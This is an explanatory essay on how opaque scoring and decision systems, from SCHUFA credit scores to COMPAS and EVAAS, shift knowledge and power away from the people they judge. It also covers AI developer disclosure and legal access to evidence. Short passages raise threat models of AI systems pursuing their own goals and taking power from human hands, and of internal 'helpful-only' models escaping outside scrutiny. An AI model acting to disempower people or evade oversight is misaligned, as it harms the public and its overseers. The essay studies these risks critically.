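# How opaque AI systems concentrate knowledge and power, and what people lose

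## The argument that opaque AI systems shift power

Companies and public bodies increasingly use software to score or rank people, and to make recommendations or decisions about them, such as who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit payment. Those people can seldom find out how the software works. The argument that this shifts power is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm could come about. The steps are that the organisations that build and run such systems know much more than everybody else, this knowledge gives them control, the control collects in a few hands, and individuals lose some of their ability to run their own lives. Parts of the argument come from economics and law and are older than AI.

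A German credit dispute illustrates most of this argument. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells assessments of people's creditworthiness. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), she had asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which Verfassungsblog (2023) gives as 85.96, and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which facts went into the calculation or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only passed on information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

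In this case, SCHUFA is the developer, the organisation that builds the system. The lender is the deployer, which uses the system to make or support its decisions, and OQ is the decision subject. The scoring software is an AI decision system. The term is defined by what the software does, whether or not a human approves the final decision, so it covers older statistical methods as well as newer techniques.

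The lender, which had made the decision, could not have explained the score either, as the administrative court in Wiesbaden pointed out. SCHUFA had the explanation but said it had made no decision. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under EU data-protection law wherever banks give the score a determining role in granting credit. OQ had complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. Five years later she had a ruling on a point of law, which the German court still had to apply, and the ruling did not disclose the weights used to calculate her score.

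### Written rules and learned models

A written rule and a learned model can both produce a number like OQ's. A person drafts the written rule, which might deduct 50 points for an unpaid bill and refuse anyone below 400. Anyone who has the text can work through it and argue that 50 is too many. A learned model starts as a general formula with many adjustable numbers. A training program repeatedly changes those numbers until the formula's outputs fit a set of past cases as closely as it can get them, such as old loans with a record of whether the borrower repaid. Nobody decides how many points an unpaid bill should deduct. If the formula is short, people can still print the result and read it. A large neural network has billions of these numbers, and the effect of one input depends on the others, so a printout would be useless to nearly everyone, often including the engineers.

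Before the formula can be applied, someone turns raw records into the quantities that go into it. For example, an account opened in 2009 becomes "age of oldest account". The SAFE Finance Blog, discussing what EU law entitles consumers to know, suggests that a full explanation would arguably cover both this step and the model.

SCHUFA has since moved towards the written end of the range. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that it cut about 250 data attributes to twelve published criteria in March 2026. SCHUFA describes the new score as points that a person can add up. Someone with no payment defaults gets 264 points on that criterion, out of a possible 999 overall. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. A consumer can therefore work out by hand that a newly settled default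 means 164 fewer points than no default, and still 112 fewer after two years. The points may well have come from fitting a model to data, but now that SCHUFA has published them, they work as a written rule.

A system is opaque to a person or group if they cannot find out how it reaches its outputs, so the same system can be opaque to some people and not to others. The old score was opaque to OQ and her lender but, as far as the judgment shows, not to SCHUFA.

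### Knowing more than the other side

Economists have studied unequal knowledge for decades, usually under the name asymmetric information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2001), which announced a Nobel prize for work on the subject, defines it as a situation in which actors on one side of a market have much better information than those on the other. The standard example, from the economist George Akerlof, is a used-car seller who knows better than the buyer whether the car is any good.

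Suppose half the used cars in a town are sound and worth 10,000 euros to a buyer, and the other half are bad and worth 4,000. The owners of sound cars will not sell for less than 8,000. A buyer who cannot tell the cars apart will pay at most the average, 7,000, so the owners of sound cars keep them. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to 4,000. Credit can fail in the same way. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) reports Akerlof's result that borrowers with weak prospects may crowd out everyone else when lenders have imperfect information.

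In that textbook case the borrower knows more than the lender, and a credit bureau helps to narrow the gap, which benefits lenders and reliable borrowers. OQ's case reverses this. She still knew her own plans best, but SCHUFA, which according to Huertas holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, knew how her record compared with other people's and how each entry affected her score. In the threat model, a knowledge asymmetry is a lasting gap, in either direction, in which one side knows much more than the other about the system, the data or the other party.

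Akerlof's example also shows that knowing more does not by itself give someone power, which is roughly the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even over the resistance of others. The owner of a sound car knows more than the buyer but loses by it, because he cannot prove what he knows. In OQ's case, SCHUFA's knowledge gave it power because lenders acted on its score.

The usual answer to opacity is a trust framework, a published set of properties that an AI system should have if people are to trust it. SCHUFA's new score came with a small one, whose four principles Huertas lists as explainability, transparency, "influenceability" and fairness. Transparency means making information about a system available to a stated audience. For OQ, that would have meant a list of criteria and weights, while explainability would have meant reasons for her score of 85.96 that she could follow. Contestability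 is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. It would have given OQ a real chance of getting the wrong entries removed and her loan application reconsidered. It is not among SCHUFA's four principles, although EU data-protection law gives people a right to contest many automated decisions.

### The seven premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Systems that the affected people cannot inspect make, or largely settle, a growing share of consequential decisions.
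2. The builders and operators of these systems therefore know far more than the people affected.
3. This gap gives the builders and operators power over those people.
4. AI gathers such knowledge and control in few hands.
5. Individuals lose agency as a result.
6. At scale the losses become society-wide and hard to reverse.
7. Transparency would prevent or reduce them.

OQ's case supports some of these premises better than others. It is one example of premise 1 and cannot show that the share is growing. The inference in premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because her lender used the score but knew little more about it than she did. An operator can lack knowledge that the builder has. On premise 3, the Wiesbaden court said fairly bluntly that the score normally determines whether, and on what terms, a business will contract with someone.

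Premise 4 is about the centralisation of control, the movement of decision rights from many people or organisations to few. SCHUFA's reform centralises control slightly. One score is replacing six industry-specific ones, so banks, phone companies and mail-order firms will all use the same number. About a quarter of the firms that used the industry scores had switched by March 2026, and the old scores stay available until the end of 2028. But AI cannot be the main explanation for SCHUFA's position, because the company dates from 1927 and relies on pooling other companies' records. The argument needs evidence that AI adds to centralisation, for instance through foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused in many products.

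Agency, in premise 5, is a person's ability to understand their situation, choose by their own values, and contest what others decide about them. OQ clearly lacked understanding, because she could not tell whether the entries she disputed had lowered her score at all. Whether that is a loss depends on what her situation is compared with. A bank manager in 1960 could turn a customer down on a hunch and explain nothing, and someone refused by a formula may be better off than that customer. Defenders of the premise need to say what people had before, or what they could reasonably have had instead.

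SCHUFA's own figures give a sense of the scale involved in premise 6. The company says that under the new formula 83 percent of consumers stay in the same score class, 9 percent go up and 8 percent go down. If those shares hold for everyone on file, a single revision by the company moves more than five million people down a class and somewhat more up. No single loan officer could affect that many people. However, the revision is also evidence against the words "hard to reverse", because SCHUFA made it after the courts had made its old secrecy very difficult to maintain.

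It is also an early trial of premise 7, and the results so far are mixed. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, quotes a consumer whose rating fell to "good" without any change in their finances that could explain it. The consumer calls the drop "neither transparent nor justified". Complaints don't show how common this is, but they do show that publishing a formula need not satisfy the people it marks down. SCHUFA also did not publish everything. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that two German news organisations found further scoring models alongside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), SCHUFA disputes that it is less open than it claims.

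In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA must tell consumers how it arrived at an old-style score, but only under certain conditions, which the consumer must prove are met, according to taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026). Since 20 November the company has also had to disclose the strongest influences on its score, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026).

The first six premises more or less build on one another, so they are less likely to all be true than they may seem. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is only about 53 percent. This calculation treats each premise as simply true or false, though most can hold to a degree. The claim about transparency is separate, because disclosure could be a poor remedy even if the first six premises are all true.

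### People in control, or AI in control

In the threat model above, the problem is that other people and institutions hold power over the decision subjects. Nobody loses control of the software. SCHUFA can change its formula whenever it likes, and a court can order it to. This differs from the better-known worry that AI systems themselves will seize control.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes how AI agents, systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision, could lead to collective disempowerment, in which power either concentrates in small groups of people or leaves human hands altogether. A few companies and a few models will probably dominate the early market, so decisions that millions of people used to make separately may in effect pass to a handful. The paper gives two reasons why this might be worse than older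 concentrations of power. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks but have no such control over an AI system. And if people cannot see why a system acted as it did, they cannot judge whether they would have agreed to it, which the paper treats as a condition of legitimate authority. The passage is short and speculative, in a paper mostly about attitudes to risk, and it offers no data, but it links opacity to concentrated power unusually directly.

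A remedy for one of the two threats can worsen the other. A better understanding of an AI system helps its developer guard against the system having goals of its own. But if the developer keeps that understanding to itself, it may worsen the threat of a developer with too much power.

The AI Risk Repository, the largest catalogue of AI risks, separates the two threats but also splits up the first. This public database, from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, now holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) counted how often each subdomain appeared in a slightly smaller version, with 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Three subdomains, each in a different domain, cover parts of the seven-premise argument.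 The last row of the table is the contrasting case, AI that acts against human goals.

| Subdomain | Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Human-computer interaction | 3% | 33% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | Socioeconomic and environmental | 4% | 41% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 3% | 33% |
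| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7% | 48% |

These figures measure how often the people who write risk taxonomies mention something, not how likely or how bad it is. The Repository classes lack of transparency as a technical shortcoming, a difficulty in understanding or explaining what a system does. OQ's problem fits that category awkwardly, because SCHUFA could have explained what its system did but chose not to. The Repository describes power centralisation as favouring those who own or have access to powerful AI, without mentioning what they know. Its loss of agency category includes people who willingly hand over their decisions. The Repository covers opacity, power and lost agency separately, but has no entry for the claims that hidden workings lead to power and that power leads to lost agency.

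### Older versions of the argument

Those links have a longer history outside AI. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis wrote of "monopolies of knowledge" around 1950, in books such as *Empire and Communications*. When a medium is hard to master, as Egyptian writing was, the few who master it gain power over everyone who depends on it. Innis also thought that such monopolies tend to provoke competition and get replaced, often by a cheaper medium that develops at the margins of society. His view is a reason to be careful about calling the shift in power "hard to reverse".

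The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that knowledge and power increase each other. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he described how schools, hospitals and armies examined people and kept files on them, turning each person into a case. The institutions could gather this knowledge because they already had power over people, and the files added to that power. Credit files work similarly. Schaaf notes that people looking for a flat in Germany often have to buy a SCHUFA report first. Applicants hand over information because they need the flat, so premise 3 may describe only one direction of the relation between knowledge and power.

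The closest precursor to this argument is *The Black Box Society* (2015) by the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who wrote about credit bureaus, search engines and banks. He complained that such firms observe people in ever finer detail while trade secrecy and complexity hide the firms' own methods. The title uses "black box" to mean both the recorder that logs an aircraft's flight data and a device whose inner workings outsiders can't see.

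## Opacity: secrecy, missing expertise and systems nobody understands

Pasquale blamed both secrecy and complexity for keeping outsiders uninformed, and the two need different remedies. A company can end its secrecy by publishing its formula, as SCHUFA largely did, but publishing a large neural network does little to help people understand it. To judge premise 1, about the growing share of decisions made by systems people cannot inspect, we need to know why people cannot inspect them.

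### Why people cannot see inside

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code and so a published program is little use to them. The third is a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning, because nothing in a model's training favours steps that a person would recognise. Burrell's example is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, one on top of the other. The network adds up weighted values from individual pixels, several times over, without breaking the task down into loops and bars, and it usually gets the right answer.

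It is clearest who benefits from secrecy. The developer keeps competitors from copying its work and critics from checking it, and the deployer can tell a rejected applicant that the system decided. Technical illiteracy favours whoever can pay for experts, usually developers and large deployers, even if nobody planned it. When nobody understands a system, it is harder to say who benefits, because the developer is ignorant too. The developer may still get more accurate predictions, and it gets an excuse for not explaining them. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) points out that the developer chooses the type of model, and that one people can understand often performs nearly as well. Even when nobody can understand the model, the developer can disclose what it trained the model to predict, on which data, and how often the model is wrong.

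In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks an explanation. Opacity is "shallow" if the people affected cannot find out how a system reached its output, but the institution running it could if it wanted to. He regards this as a matter of power. If even experts cannot explain the output after research, he calls the opacity "standard" or black-box opacity, which is roughly Burrell's mismatch. He reserves "deep" opacity for questions that no expert could answer, however good the design. For instance, nobody can promise that an anonymised dataset will never identify anyone, because that depends on future methods of analysis and on what other data someone combines with it. Deep opacity mainly undermines consent to data collection. In disputes like OQ's, it matters more whether the opacity is shallow or standard, because if it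 is shallow, the institution could answer the question.

In practice, the two kinds of opacity can be hard to tell apart. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that someone competent to understand a model may still fail to because it has too many connections to examine. If the developer retrains the model every few weeks, a full review may describe a version that is no longer in use. To a person refused a loan, such a model is as bad as one that nobody could ever understand. A regulator has more options, since it can order the developer to retrain the model less often or to keep the old versions.

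### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report the judge received before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

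Northpointe treated the way COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see it. An expert witness for Loomis said the court did not know whether the tool had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw.

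The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the comparison. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge, including a list of 21 questions with their answers, such as 12 previous arrests, so he could check those answers and argue that the scores were wrong. But the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not be the deciding factor, and any report that contains one must include a warning to the judge that the company keeps the weights secret, that Wisconsin has not yet validated the tool on its own population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that all seven justices agreed on the result and that the tool's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined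 to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

This reasoning has an obvious gap, because Loomis could confirm that the tool had his 12 arrests right but not whether it gave them a sensible weight. The warnings don't supply the missing information, so a judge who reads "high risk" next to a caution cannot work out how far to discount the score. The court had a stronger basis for saying that the score had not decided the case, since the sentencing judge said he would have passed the same sentence without it. His statement may well be true, but nobody can check it.

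### A secret formula for rating teachers

A federal court in Texas was harder to satisfy. From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. In outline, the model compares how much a teacher's students improve in standardised tests with the average improvement across the state, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scores below −2 is placed in the lowest of five categories, though an expert witness pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 are not meaningfully different. The district used these scores to define "ineffective" teachers and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of them.

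Education Week (2017) reported that neither the district nor the teachers could see how SAS calculated the scores. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. According to the federal court's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), the teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any individual teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that to correct one score, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's result. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

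The judge drew on a case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, which an appeals court had found unfair. He held that teachers must also have an opportunity to test the evidence against them. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency cannot give people due process while using a secret formula, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact.

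In this pretrial ruling, the judge allowed only the claim about fair procedure to proceed. The judge threw out the claim that the scores were irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. The two sides then settled. According to the union's press release, which the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017) republished, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge them.

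Both cases involved deliberate secrecy. As far as the two opinions show, Northpointe and SAS understood their own products, so the opacity was shallow in Müller's sense, except that the judge and the school district that relied on the scores could not see how they were calculated either. The outcomes differed partly because Loomis could check what went into his score, unlike the Houston teachers, whose scores depended on other teachers' students. Another reason was that COMPAS was officially one factor among several, while Houston had made low scores a ground for dismissal.

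The two cases are good evidence that systems that the affected people cannot inspect influence serious decisions, and in Houston came close to determining them. They are weaker evidence that the share of serious decisions influenced by such systems is growing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin described how risk tools had spread from probation and parole offices to sentencing, and several states had passed laws requiring them. But Houston stopped using EVAAS in 2016, before it lost in court. Neither opinion includes a count of decisions, and the use of scores can grow without more of them being secret.

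### Why deciders may prefer secrecy

Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the system or that people would game it. School officials in New York City give both reasons for not telling parents how the admissions lottery works. Cofone and Strandburg argue that nobody should take such claims at face value, because the people who make them have something to gain.

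Their argument rests on what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as someone selling a house, relies on an agent who knows more and has his own interests. The estate agent may push for a quick sale at a low price, because most of the extra money from a better offer would go to the seller. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the developers and deployers of decision systems as its agents. This is easier to accept for a court or a school district than for a private lender, which also answers to its owners. They include lenders because the law already gives lenders duties to the public, such as not discriminating, and outsiders cannot easily see whether lenders fulfil them.

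A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a score. The lender pays for a better proxy, but much of the benefit goes to people it would otherwise have refused by mistake. It therefore has a reason to spend too little, or to fix only the errors that get noticed. Amazon once developed recruitment software that learned from its past hiring and put women at a disadvantage. A company with many more good applicants than vacancies is barely affected when its software rejects one of them, but that applicant may miss out on a career.

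A developer that has cut corners also has a reason to hide this, but can hardly say so. Trade secrecy and the risk that people will game the system are more acceptable reasons to give. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both concerns are sometimes genuine, so they set out conditions for each.

Gaming is a serious risk only if the proxy is loose enough to allow it, people can easily change the disclosed factor, and the change improves their score without making them more deserving. A charity that looks for committed staff by asking for ten hours of past volunteering invites gaming, but if it asks for ten hours a week over five years, hardly anyone will fake commitment for that long. By this test, fear of gaming could not justify hiding how much COMPAS counts past arrests, because a defendant cannot undo them.

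Trade secrecy is supposed to let innovators recover their investment, but this justification is weak when a government has already paid for a custom-built system. The workings of decision systems are also unusually easy to keep secret. A competitor can buy a rival's machine and take it apart, but a scoring system gives each person a single result, and only the organisation that runs it sees all the results. The secret can therefore last longer than the original investment would justify.

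### Two lenders with the same error rate

Cofone and Strandburg want organisations to publish an error profile showing how often a system refuses people it should approve and approves people it should refuse, both for the whole population and for each significant group. These figures would not help applicants cheat or competitors copy the formula, so neither concern is a good reason to hide a system's mistakes.

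Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In each group, 400 people would repay and 100 would default. Each lender makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10 percent.

| | Lender 1, group A | Lender 1, group B | Lender 2, group A | Lender 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but refused (of 400) | 35 | 35 | 10 | 60 |
| Would default, but approved (of 100) | 15 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
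| All errors (of 500) | 50 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| All approvals (of 500) | 380 | 380 | 415 | 345 |

Each lender approves 760 people, of whom 30 default, and wrongly refuses 70 others. If the loans are all alike, the lenders make the same profit, so Lender 2 has no financial reason to prefer Lender 1's pattern of mistakes. But 60 of Lender 2's 100 mistakes are refusals of creditworthy people in group B. At Lender 2, a creditworthy applicant has a 15 percent chance of refusal in group B and a 2.5 percent chance in group A. Most of Lender 2's loans that default also go to group A.

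Cofone and Strandburg call a difference of this kind between groups "disparate asymmetry". Their real-world example is COMPAS. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but its errors about Black defendants were more often false predictions that they would reoffend, while its errors about white defendants were more often false predictions that they would not. Northpointe disputes the analysis behind this finding.

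Unequal errors do not prove that anyone designed the system badly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in 2016 that if two groups default or reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both groups will almost always produce unequal error rates. Lender 2 cannot use this defence, because both groups repay equally often. Among the people it approves, 6 percent of group A default but only 1.4 percent of group B, which suggests that it holds group B to a stricter standard. The lender might reply that it has less data on group B. If so, the next question would be what it would cost to collect better data.

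A real lender would have trouble filling in the first row of the table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the figure from test data or from a more thorough review of a sample of cases. They would say that a lender with no estimate fails a minimum standard. Even without an estimate, the approvals give some indication, and anyone with the lender's records can count them. Lender 2 approves 83 percent of group A and 69 percent of group B.

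### Disclosure by stages

Under their scheme, both lenders would first publish their error profiles and approval rates, how they calculated these figures, and how well the training data represents the applicants. Lender 2's figures would then create a rebuttable presumption, meaning the regulator would assume a design problem until the lender gave a good explanation. If it couldn't, the lender would have to disclose more, such as the factors in its model, their weights or parts of its code.

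Who should see these details depends on what they could do with them. Applicants could use a list of factors to correct mistakes or improve their finances, though some might fake the ones that are easy to fake. Competitors could use the details to copy the model or build a better one. Lender 2 might therefore publish the factors that are hard to fake and give the complete model only to an independent auditor or an expert agency. If a refused applicant sued, a court could let the applicant's experts examine the model but order them not to share it.

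This would have helped in Houston, where the district had nobody check the scores. As Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge, however, an auditor also knows more than the public and may have interests of their own, particularly if the lender pays them. Cofone and Strandburg do not say how big a gap between groups should trigger the presumption. Regulators would have to choose a figure, and lenders would no doubt dispute it.

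### Are human deciders any easier to inspect?

Human loan officers do not publish error profiles either. John Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that there may be a double standard. In Müller's summary of the argument in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), people demand that machines meet a high standard of explanation that human decision-makers sometimes fail to meet. The Wisconsin justices made a similar point in *Loomis*, writing that decisions about treatment and the length of supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice.

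*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) argues that, with the right rules in place, algorithms can be easier to audit than people. An investigator can run the same application through a model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results. A loan officer can't be tested this way because he will remember the first application, and he may sincerely misremember why he turned it down.

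The objection succeeds against anyone who wants a complete account of a model's inner workings before allowing its use, since nobody asks that of a judge. As Müller says, people want deciders to justify their decisions to some extent, and they expect more justification when more is at stake. The objection also succeeds where investigators can run the model, have records of its past decisions, and can compare its errors with those of the people it replaced. If Lender 2's loan officers used to refuse 25 percent of the creditworthy applicants in group B, a model that refuses 15 percent of them is an improvement, even if it is hard to interpret.

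The advantage Kleinberg describes depends on access, so it is lost when the vendor keeps investigators out. Texas law lets a teacher facing dismissal cross-examine every adverse witness, so she could have made a head teacher who gave her a bad rating defend it. But she had nobody useful to question about an EVAAS score, because the district did not know how SAS had arrived at it and SAS would not say.

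## What AI developers know that the public does not

SAS knew how it rated Houston's teachers, but the teachers and the school district did not. Developers of foundation models have a similar advantage over far more people, because one model can be used in many products. So Premise 2, that builders and operators know far more than the people affected, should be easiest to confirm for the companies that build the most capable models.

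AI developers know what they trained a model on and how much computing power that took. They know how well their unreleased models perform and what work those models already do inside the company. They can see from their logs what people ask a model and how it answers, and they are often the first to find out when a model has done something it should not have. They publish some of this, but how much varies a great deal.

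### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group of university researchers has measured what AI companies disclose since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information, such as the size of the training data, and a company gets one point if it discloses enough and zero otherwise. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems.

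The researchers asked 23 companies to fill in a report. Seven did, and the team wrote reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89 percent of the 1,300 judgements, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. A high score therefore partly reflects the effort a company put into responding.

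The average was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest so far, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. Among the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Scores also differed by subject.

| Area | Example of what the researchers look for | Average share of points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
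| Data properties | Size and languages of the training data | 15% |
| Usage data | How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Compute | Computing power and energy used in training | 26% |
| Impact | Which products and large customers rely on the model | 29% |
| Risks | Results of risk tests, published at release | 32% |
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the company forbids | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | Advice and tools for using the model safely | 75% |

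Companies are fairly open about the rules for their users but say little about how they made their models or what has happened since release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. All 13 companies say which uses they forbid, but none gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

Twelve of the 13 companies publish test results showing what their models can do, but none adequately discloses how far the test questions overlap with the training data. A model that has already seen the questions may do well from memory, so outsiders cannot tell how much a good result means.

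Releasing the model does not solve this. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their main models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, but the three companies average only about 30 points. The weights do not come with a list of the training data.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM sells to other businesses, which have reason to ask how it made a model because they take on some of the risk when they build on it. The model also cost only about $10 million, by IBM's own estimate. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that probably used the most. A company competing to build the strongest model might lose more by being this open than IBM did.

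### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. The 2025 edition has nine of them unchanged, 36 reworked from earlier indicators and 55 new ones. Several indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in broad terms, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it trained the model for in the later stages of development. A company that published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have lost points.

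The companies changed too. Four joined the Index in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, shows that all four did badly. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and the other two 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall. Five companies from 2024 also dropped out, which makes the comparison even less exact.

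Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came out very late. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. This matters for more than the scores, because companies had used their 2024 reports to publish information they had never made public.

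The Index is stronger evidence of low disclosure in both 2023 and 2025 than of a collapse between those years. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet, so the latest scores describe models that were current in May 2025.

Developers do not know everything either. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, told the researchers that they lack information about how customers use their models. A bank that builds a loan adviser on such a model may know what the adviser tells people when the developer does not. OQ's lender, by contrast, used a score that only the builder could explain.

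### Seven advantages in a legal dispute

A lawsuit is one of the few ways to make a company reveal more than it wants to. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined what happens when people try. They identify seven things that a developer or deployer usually has and its challenger lacks:

1. The model, which the company can run on new inputs or examine from the inside.
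2. The data used to train and test it.
3. Documentation, meaning internal records of how and why people designed it as they did.
4. Logs of what the system did once it was in use.
5. Expertise in building and testing such systems.
6. Compute, the processing power needed to run large tests or repeat the training.
7. Infrastructure, the software tools that make this work manageable.

A court can order a company to hand over the model, data, documentation and logs if they still exist. In a Canadian visa case, the immigration department's software produced spreadsheets for officers, but the department deleted them every day, so a refused applicant could not find out what the officer had seen. Even a challenger who gets the material may lack the experts, computing power or tools to use it.

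In its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times wanted to know which of its articles were in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines, remote computers on which they could search the data. The Times had spent over 150 hours searching when all the search programs and results stored on one machine disappeared. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI said the cause was improper handling of the machine. The court now seems to have decided that OpenAI should search for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This shifts the work to the side that knows the data, although the search will miss articles paraphrased on other sites.

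It can be hard to get access to a system's code, even in court. TrueAllele is a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A California court reasoned in 2015 that the defence already understood the method from patents and published articles. But a description of a method can leave out choices that affect the result. When auditors examined the code of FST, a similar program, they found that it ignored some of the less informative parts of the DNA, which made defendants look more likely to be guilty. The documentation did not reveal this. The auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case. A New Jersey court later cited FST when it granted access to TrueAllele.

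Without FST, the New Jersey defendant would have found it much harder to say what he expected to find in the code. A challenger has to justify a request for access but needs the hidden information to do so, a problem Cen and colleagues call the "privatization of proof". The figure of 21 out of 24 may not apply more widely, because TrueAllele is a single product and much simpler than a foundation model, but the challenger's problem is the same.

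Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A challenger who cannot see the source code may learn enough by running the system on thousands of test cases, provided the company supplies good documentation and enough computing power. A judge can then protect a real trade secret while still giving the challenger a way to examine the system.

### Models that only the developer uses

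When a company releases a model, customers can at least complain about its faults, researchers can test it and journalists can write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. Such models often have fewer safeguards and more freedom to act. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request, and may let these models read the company's code or start training runs.

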